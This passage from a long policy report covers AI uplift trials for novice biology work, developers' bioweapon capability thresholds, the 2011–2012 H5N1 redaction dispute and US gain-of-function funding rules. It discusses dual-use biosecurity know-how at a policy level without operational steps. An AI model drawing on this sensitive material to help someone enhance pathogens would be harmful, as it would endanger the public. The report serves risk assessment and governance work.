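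Gorman's map became hazardous because it was complete and linked related information, and the bomb designs because experts put the pieces together. His case shows that one patient person could assemble a picture that surprised the people responsible for the network. Nobody tested whether an attacker could have used the map to cause lasting damage. The judgment that it was dangerous rested on officials' reactions, less than two years after the attacks of September 2001.

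Phillips and Gorman are also famous because they succeeded. Nobody counted the students who tried something similar and gave up, so a reviewer can't use these two cases to estimate how likely such an attempt is to work.

### The case that written knowledge is not enough

Even Frank doubted that the secret of the bomb could fit on a few pieces of paper. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer. Two scholars of weapons programmes, Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, later made a similar argument about biology.

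Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises analysts who assume that publishing a method gives others the ability to use it. In 2002, for example, scientists announced that they had made a virus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators concluded that others could do the same. Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that their success depended on hands-on skills that other laboratories had trouble reproducing.

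In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on organisation. When Soviet officials moved production of a biological weapon to a new site, they had to send experienced staff as well as written instructions, and the transfer still took years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with a nerve agent in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed with biological weapons. Secrecy makes the difficulty worse, because people who are not allowed to talk to colleagues cannot learn from them.

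These histories are good evidence that access to published information is not enough to make a weapon, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the difficulty was tacit knowledge. Aum also had poor management and chose its methods badly. There have been few programmes, and historians know most about the ones that defectors, inspectors or police exposed. The Soviet programme eventually produced weapons, so for a large state the missing skill delayed the work and raised its costs but did not stop it.

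Tacit knowledge can, however, become easier to pass on. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it. A video, for example, can show a movement that a written method leaves out. A language model can go further by coaching someone through the work, explaining a step in simpler words, suggesting why an attempt failed, and adapting advice to the equipment they have. Some supposedly tacit knowledge may only have been left out of experts' papers, and a model could have learned it from manuals and discussion forums.

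Other skills are manual and visual. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory work from mentors and that reading the whole internet would not replace them. Professional scientists' experience with AI seems similar. According to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

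Security specialists tend to be more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will within two to three years. They considered the main threat to be the help it gives less-skilled people and states. Finding out whether they are right about beginners requires testing beginners in a laboratory.

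### A trial with 153 beginners

Until 2025, published trials of hands-on laboratory work had involved about ten people at most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience were given a genetic engineering exercise. Some had an AI model and others had only the internet. A trial that small can reveal problems with a study's design, but one talented participant can change the result.

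In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial, which they ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

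Hong and colleagues gave participants 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and nobody could help them. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

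| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Easiest core task, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Easiest core task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A "typical" task, estimated by pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

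The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.759). The interval is wide enough that the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people in the trial finished, which left too few successes to compare. They calculated that a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

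The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the easiest core task, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The pooled figure of 1.42 deserves more caution, since the team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

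Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That seems fair for the participants and models tested, but it doesn't rule out a smaller gain that would matter over a longer project. If a person needs to succeed at three independent tasks and AI makes success at each 1.4 times as likely, success at all three becomes about 2.7 times as likely. The trial could not test this well because it treated the tasks separately and did not require participants to combine them into one project.

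Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which made the trial easier than reality in some respects, but the fixed hours and ban on outside help made it harder. The participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask about, although heavier users did no better at the easiest core task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

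### Missing skill or bad advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and found an explanation for part of the result other than a lack of tacit knowledge.

One core task began with choosing the right materials from a list, which a person can do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed in the lab. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. Judging by what people used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method, which raises the success rate to 41%. The models had often given bad advice, including several mistakes that 2026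 models no longer make.

Models cannot easily give someone manual skill, but developers can correct the bad advice models give, so the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about later models. Hands-on skill still matters, since 17 of the 29 failed anyway. No one can know how many of the people who chose badly would have succeeded with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift, but a reanalysis of old records can't measure it.

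Results already differ for computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a range of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Many of the AI models were ones Hong and colleagues had also used. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

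The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so uplift could rise without a new model if people learn to use them well. A fourfold gain on written questions is compatible with an uncertain gain of about 1.4-fold in the laboratory, because a person can answer a question correctly and still be unable to do the lab work.

### How developers judge stronger models

AI developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone has run a long trial. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, "CB-1", if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It meets the second, "CB-2", which concerns new kinds of weapon, if it can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced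 team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic found it difficult to say confidently whether Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities, but applied the matching protections. By 1 September 2026 it was more definite about Claude Mythos 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) states that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. The company held this judgment "with some uncertainty". It had called the same judgment about the earlier Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who meant harm.

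The evidence behind these judgments varies. Anthropic used only automated tests for Opus 5 because it considered Mythos 5 the stronger model. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology knowledge test where experts had averaged 0.221. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic also had specialists probe the model and judge its help, a method called expert red-teaming, and ran two trials with human participants. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the protocols was fully workable.

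Such trials were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers in July 2025 and listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic's verdict on CB-1 can be consistent with the laboratory trial, in which beginners got no clear benefit, because the models in the trial were more than a year older than Mythos 5.1. A developer also has reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, because safeguards are easier to relax than a catastrophe is to reverse. The verdict's weakness is that Anthropic defines the threshold, chooses most of the tests and interprets the results. It can also change the definition, as it did for novel weapons in its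 August *Risk Report* (2026), which makes verdicts from different months harder to compare.

### Choosing a test

Written tests are most useful when a model does badly. If it cannot answer a virologist's questions, it is unlikely to be much help to a beginner. A developer can also repeat the test within days for each new model. A high score is harder to interpret. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cautions that AI-generated biological designs may not be viable, and someone has to make and test them to find out. Many written tests also use tidier evidence than a laboratory provides. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that charts and images selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work, which is partly why OpenAI built a test of 100 routine tasks from raw experimental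 data.

Expert red-teaming can find dangers that no question writer anticipated, because a specialist can follow up a promising answer or notice that a confident-sounding one is wrong. It is suited to testing whether a model could help people who are already skilled. But a specialist may fill in gaps in an answer without noticing, and so overestimate what a beginner could do with it. The judgments also come from a few people, and outsiders usually cannot see the conversations behind them.

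Of these methods, only a laboratory trial measures whether people can do the work. It is slow, and for ethical reasons researchers have to use harmless substitutes. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, put the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million, compared with its estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading written tests of biology. Staff were harder to find than money, because the trial needed four people's dedicated work for more than a year. A trial with expert teams would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

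The trial improved on expert guesswork. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, and both figures were much too high. METR considers the correction to the first figure valuable in itself, because people had disagreed about how well beginners could do unaided. The forecasters also seemed to see barriers other than laboratory skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that, if a future study found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

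A sensible reviewer would therefore use written tests to decide when a closer look is needed, experts to work out which kinds of help matter, and laboratory trials to check whether the first two methods give exaggerated results. If the results differ, the reviewer would do well to find out why before averaging them, as the reanalysis of the 2025 trial shows.

### When a baseline goes out of date

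According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the 153-person trial was running. METR proposes running a laboratory trial perhaps twice a year, with written tests to cover the models released in between. The proposal relies on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem. That may be acceptable for a closed model when misuse is unlikely, but it does not work for an open-weight model because the developer can't recall the copies.

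The comparison group also becomes outdated. To create an internet-only group, Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including the summaries that search engines now show. Such a group is still useful for measuring what AI has added in total, but it is a poor guide to what a particular new model adds, because most people who might use that model already have access to others.

If the baseline is updated with each new model, a large increase in risk can go unnoticed because it happens in small steps. If each of five successive models makes success 1.2 times as likely as the model before it, a reviewer who compares each with its predecessor might approve all five, but together they make success about 2.5 times as likely (1.2⁵). Reviewing items one at a time has the same weakness, here spread over months. One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline as well, which shows how far the total risk has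 risen. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, compared a model's help for beginners with the tools available in 2021. The updated baseline is still useful for showing what withholding the next model would achieve.

An editor or data holder needs the same two figures, but better AI can change how much withholding a dataset achieves. It achieves less if a model can find substitutes in the published literature, and more if the data are new and the model can extract more from them than any person could. A 2024 judgment that a dataset adds little to what is public may therefore be wrong in 2026, even if nobody has published anything new on the subject.

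## Redacting a paper: the H5N1 bird flu dispute

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a flu conference in Malta that his team had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had independently reached a similar result. H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. If it ever spread like ordinary flu, it could cause a devastating pandemic.

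The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Fouchier, in Rotterdam, sent his manuscript to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, sent his to the British journal *Nature*. According to Gottron and Shea's 2013 report for the US Congress, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, NIH did not know the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their manuscripts. By then the only decision left was whether to publish.

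### The board recommends redaction

That autumn, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. Its voting members were experts in biology, law, security and other fields. The board had no legal authority to control publication or demand changes (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Ehrlich (2014, *H5N1*) recalls that she and the other members spent hundreds of hours on the manuscripts, always in closed meetings.

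On 20 December, NIH announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also recommended that the authors say more about the purpose of the work and their safety precautions. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it.

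Board members explained their unanimous decision in a January 2012 article, reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013). They judged the potential harm to be of "unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefit of full publication, because the details might help a person, organisation or government make similar viruses. They thought announcing the basic result would be enough to warn the world to prepare. They acknowledged that the recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their situation to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s.

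According to Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the board also feared that publishing the full papers would draw more laboratories into this research and so raise the chance of an accident. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this concern as secondary, at least at first.

In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to withhold a data hazard and release an idea hazard. Releasing the idea carried some risk, because before the experiments nobody knew whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals, and anyone hoping to misuse it would have wanted to know. But Fouchier had already announced the result in Malta, so the board could not have kept it secret.

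*Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to redact the papers if the US government found a way to give the full text to researchers and health officials who needed it. On 20 January Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which ended up lasting a year.

### The World Health Organization disagrees

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including the lead researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". The group preferred full publication because health agencies could use the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and the findings might also help with vaccines.

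The practical objections were at least as important. Some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what the editors had removed, because both teams had used well-known methods. No one had a way to send the missing details to legitimate users around the world while keeping them confidential. The group still wanted the journals to wait for a safety review and a campaign to explain the research to the public.

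Most of the participants were flu researchers, and WHO had told them the meeting was not meant to debate the wider social questions. The meeting's report is therefore better evidence that redaction would have been hard to carry out than that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. David Fidler, a specialist in international law, pointed out that the meeting had not broken the deadlock, because the US government and the NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, still opposed full publication.

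### Why the board changed its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members received the revised manuscripts, unpublished data on H5N1 in the wild and a classified security briefing. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarification.

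The majority thought the revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could use them to cause harm in the near term. New evidence from the field suggested the details could improve surveillance. The majority also worried that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States seemed to be withholding findings that mattered to public health. But they said Fouchier should not add information that would let someone make a virus with both properties.

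The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as lethal as the natural strain, and they called his data "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently, so health agencies that focused on Fouchier's findings might miss the changes that mattered. Surveillance was in any case too slow to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

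Much of this disagreement was over the factual question of how dangerous the virus was. Fouchier had added to the confusion earlier by calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a description quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yet his team found that it spread less easily between ferrets than seasonal flu and made them less ill, according to Gottron and Shea. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) noted that accounts of its lethality still differed.

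The board also seems to have changed its test between January and March, so that a paper could fail the first test and pass the second. In January its members wrote that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefit. In March they favoured publishing unless the risk was direct, significant and near-term, or so great that no benefit could justify it.

Kawaoka believed the board reversed its position because its members had come to understand the public health benefits better. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought nobody should have funded the research, considered the reversal a practical decision. If redaction could not work, the remaining choice was between a full paper and none. Gottron and Shea observe that the board did not say how much weight it gave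 each factor. Some of its evidence was classified, so outsiders can't settle the question.

Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained to NIH that a flawed process had produced flawed decisions. Ehrlich complained that secrecy led to leaks and false reports, which members could not correct because they had sworn confidentiality. She also objected that the head of the NIH institute that had funded the research sat on the board as a non-voting member during the March debate. She wanted an independent commission that would give funders only a limited say over their own projects.

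On 20 April NIH announced that it and the health secretary accepted the board's new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### Did the papers supply a missing piece?

An editor considering redaction needs to know how much a paper adds to what readers can already find. There is a good case that these papers added little for an expert. The methods were standard, and Ebright thought that much of the information was already public. Gottron and Shea report that each of the genetic changes in Fouchier's paper had already been found in wild H5N1 viruses.

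Those changes were already known individually, but nobody had shown that they were enough in combination. Quist would probably have treated this new finding as expert synthesis, which his rule let officials classify, rather than as a compilation of old facts.

The value of the details also depended on the reader. A leading virologist could probably have reconstructed whatever the editors cut, while a beginner would have lacked the skill to repeat the work even with the full papers. Redaction would have mattered mainly for people in between, who could follow a published method but could not have devised it. Nobody knows how many such people there were or how many of them wanted to do harm, and an uplift trial using the real papers would have been too dangerous to run.

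Both sides had trouble being consistent about how new the findings were. Supporters of publication tended to argue that the findings were too familiar to help an attacker but new enough to help health agencies. The dissenters argued roughly the reverse, which seems easier to defend because an attacker needs only one approach that works, while a health agency that watches for specific changes benefits only if the virus develops those changes in nature.

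As a partial answer, Kawaoka suggested that agencies look for the traits that genetic changes produce rather than for particular changes. The research would then be useful even if wild viruses evolved differently. His suggestion also weakens the argument that every agency needed the full details, although somebody had to study them to learn which traits mattered.

### Why nobody could share the full version

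The board did not reject redaction in principle. Even in March, the majority and the dissenters agreed on the critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The board expected more papers that would require one.

The US government had no such system because its advisers had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, told a congressman in April 2012 that officials had found serious legal and procedural obstacles to creating a system in time (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, 2012).

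One obstacle was that US policy had no middle category. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) explain that a 1985 presidential directive let the government either leave fundamental research open or classify it. Both had served on the board, and they considered classification impractical because the teams had done the work in an unclassified setting.

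Export control offered a possible way round this, but a funder that reserved the right to check a few dangerous papers could have burdened entire projects. The US rules exempt fundamental research, and research loses that status if the government requires a security review before publication. Gottron and Shea explain that foreign scientists might then need export licences to take part in the work, even inside an American laboratory.

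Freedom-of-information law was a problem for any system run by a US agency. The papers were unclassified, so an agency that held the full text would have needed an exemption other than national security secrecy to refuse a request for it.

The attempt at secrecy also came too late. Fouchier had already spoken in Malta, and Ebright said that many flu researchers had seen the papers. He expected the remaining details to leak online. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told *Nature*. Information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it is created, and the government still failed to contain it in the *Progressive* case.

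Finally, many of the people who needed the details were abroad. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* observes that no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries provide flu virus samples in return for a share in the benefits of the research. Gottron and Shea warn that some countries might have seen restricted access as a breach of this agreement and become less willing to send samples. If enough people had received the papers to satisfy these countries, the details would have been hard to keep secure.

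*Nature* commissioned its own assessment, which favoured full publication, and its editors decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access. The editors of *Science* instead supported an international system for sharing such findings with people who needed them.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) explains that a 2009 European Union regulation requires a licence to export certain items with both civil and military uses. These items include highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and related technical information, and sending a file by email counts as export. The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. No European government had previously applied it to a scientific manuscript.

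In April 2012 Fouchier announced that he would not apply for a licence because he considered his work exempt and did not want to set a precedent. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported.

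Ron Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court, arguing that he had never needed an export license to publish. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and therefore went beyond basic research. It also held that courts should interpret the exemptions strictly and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic. Fouchier had made his case harder by promoting the research as useful for surveillance and vaccines.

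An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in July 2015 on procedural grounds. Erasmus already had its licence, so the lower court should not have heard the case. The judges did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said that scientists still generally believed they had to apply for a licence. Anyone who objected would need to go to court before applying. He also thought it unclear how the rule applied to a paper in a Dutch journal, which might reach the rest of the world within minutes.

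An export licence can bind an author, unlike the NSABB's advice. But a list of organisms is a crude way to choose which papers to examine. Fouchier pointed out that the EU list omitted H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had killed 43 people in China in 2013. He could therefore do similar experiments on it without a licence, while hundreds of papers a year on listed organisms might need one.

The Dutch government also had only two options, to allow publication or to forbid it. Enemark proposes a third, a "targeted export" permit that would authorise scientists to send their findings to selected recipients. The permit would give redaction a legal basis in the country that issued it. Somebody would still have to choose the recipients, and the authors would probably lose some of the career benefits of publication.

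### Decisions before and after

The 2011 recommendation departed from earlier practice. In 2005 scientists prepared two papers on the virus they had reconstructed from the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed around 50 million people. The US government, which had funded the research, consulted the newly formed NSABB, whose members agreed that the papers should be published. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, argued that the work could help prevent another pandemic, a benefit that far outweighed the risk. A *New York Times* opinion article compared the published genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction.

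Also in 2005, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of how vulnerable the US milk supply was to deliberate poisoning. Like Gorman's map of fibre-optic cables, the study worried people because it identified weak points in an ordinary commercial system. The decision to publish caused an outcry. The health department had tried to discourage the journal from publishing the study but had no power to stop it.

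*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes later disputes about another bird flu virus and about horsepox. Editors and reviewers eventually favoured publishing, as they had with the 1918 virus and H5N1.

By contrast, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* promised to keep the genetic sequence from a 2013 botulinum toxin paper confidential until an antidote was available. Existing antitoxins turned out to work. Lewis and colleagues criticised the decision, but Imperiale and Casadevall still think that withholding the sequence was responsible given what people knew at the time, despite the delay it caused.

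This redaction was much easier to carry out because the sensitive part was a single sequence, which the journal could remove without changing the rest of the paper, and the authors agreed to withhold it. The journal also set a condition for ending the secrecy. The redaction's main weakness was that too few independent scientists could check whether the toxin was as dangerous as its discoverers thought.

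### What redaction needs

These cases suggest six conditions for redaction to work. The H5N1 papers met almost none of them.

1. Readers must be unable to work out the missing details easily. An editor can test this by asking a few trusted experts to fill the gaps. Today the editor should also try a secure AI model, much as Klein proposed for declassified documents.
2. The decision has to come before the authors give talks or circulate drafts. This is one reason why US policy since 2012 has tried to identify risky research before it reaches a journal.
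3. Somebody needs the authority to decide who may see the full version, to consider new applicants, and to penalise people who pass it on. For flu research, the recipients have to include health officials in the countries that supply the viruses.
4. The law has to allow something between open publication and classification. That means a lawful way to send the details abroad and protection from freedom-of-information requests.
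5. The authors have to cooperate, or be under an obligation to do so. Imperiale and Casadevall warn that an author whom one journal turns down can post the paper on a preprint server, which makes papers public before peer review, or pay a less scrupulous journal to publish it.
6. Independent scientists must be able to check the claimed danger early on, and there should be a date or event that triggers a fresh decision about release.

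No single journal can meet the third and fourth conditions. In 2025 *Science* published a paper whose authors had arranged tiered access to its sensitive parts, but such arrangements are still unusual. A 2026 proposal, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on criteria for redaction. It also recommends secure platforms that give approved researchers different levels of access and record how they use it.

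## Reviewing risky research before it is funded

When the H5N1 manuscripts reached the journals, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his at a conference. A funder acts before there is anything to leak, and can refuse the money or ask for a safer design. But a funder has to judge results before anyone has them. NIH paid for both bird flu projects without recognising them as dual-use. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) points out that an experiment can make a pathogen more dangerous even if the researchers never intended it.

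### From 2012 to Executive Order 14292

In March 2012, the month the NSABB reversed itself on H5N1, the US government began to move the decision to an earlier stage of research. Under its first dual-use policy, agencies had to check the projects they funded, or were considering funding, against a list of 15 agents and seven types of experiment. A second policy, published in September 2014, gave universities a role. Federally funded scientists who worked with any of the 15 agents had to alert their institutions to possible dual-use problems, as The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reported.

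In October 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The reasons included the H5N1 dispute and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. The Congressional Research Service later could not determine with certainty which of the 36 projects on the initial list had stopped.

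A review framework replaced the pause in 2017. Under it, officials would examine each proposal likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote the guidance for every agency, but only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) built a review process.

Covid-19 then made the definitions a political issue. NIH had funded experiments with bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered this work and that HHS should have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the altered versions were not more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither policy applied.

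The 2024 policy combined the dual-use and pandemic rules into one system with two categories, and NIH noted that it covered a wider range of agents. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter rules, gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the projects under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

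The policy never took full effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace it. OSTP took more than fourteen months. Meanwhile, NIH refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, as its *Implementation Update* announced. In June 2025 it ended support for such work in some foreign countries and suspended support for the rest. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments that July. ASM (2025), the microbiologists' society, complained on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back work on treatments and diagnostics.

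### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July. It abandons the list of agents and defines dangerous research by what might come of it. Research with a biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it passes two tests. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

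1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

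Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". Both H5N1 experiments would probably meet this definition, since their goal was to make a dangerous virus spread between mammals.

A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes. Under the policy, this means relevant experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

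| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | None |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Possible, after a review body checks that the work does not belong in the first row |
| In a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | None |
| Other risky work in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible, after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

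Anyone applying for federal life sciences money must first state in writing whether the proposal falls into either gain-of-function category. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write an initial risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is considering the project for funding, the researcher and committee add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, however carefully it would be done.

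The agency sends these documents to a single independent panel that reviews research for the whole government. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for an emergency or critical national security work. The agency then decides whether to approve the project. If an approved project later turns out to be dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

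Most proposals will come with a negative attestation, a statement that the research does not fall into the risky categories. Each year, the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of these attestations. At that rate, a researcher who files four false attestations has about a 68% chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.75⁴). But there is no minimum, so the review body could audit almost none. An audit also works only if the auditor recognises a risk that the researcher and the institution missed or concealed.

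An institution or researcher who breaks the policy's rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Either penalty can follow from failing to recognise unexpected dangerous research as well as from lying about it. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue recipients of its money for fraud.

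### Guidance since July

The policy left much of the detail to later guidance. Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Elsewhere, the policy gives each department 180 days to issue its own guidance, which would put that deadline in mid-January 2027.

Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. By then, NIH had issued guidance on a separate policy, for screening synthetic DNA orders. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the policy's requirements are in place. A project that NIH suspended in July 2025 and had not released would have waited about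 sixteen months by 16 November.

Researchers were therefore still without official examples of what falls on each side of the line.

### Research done only on a computer

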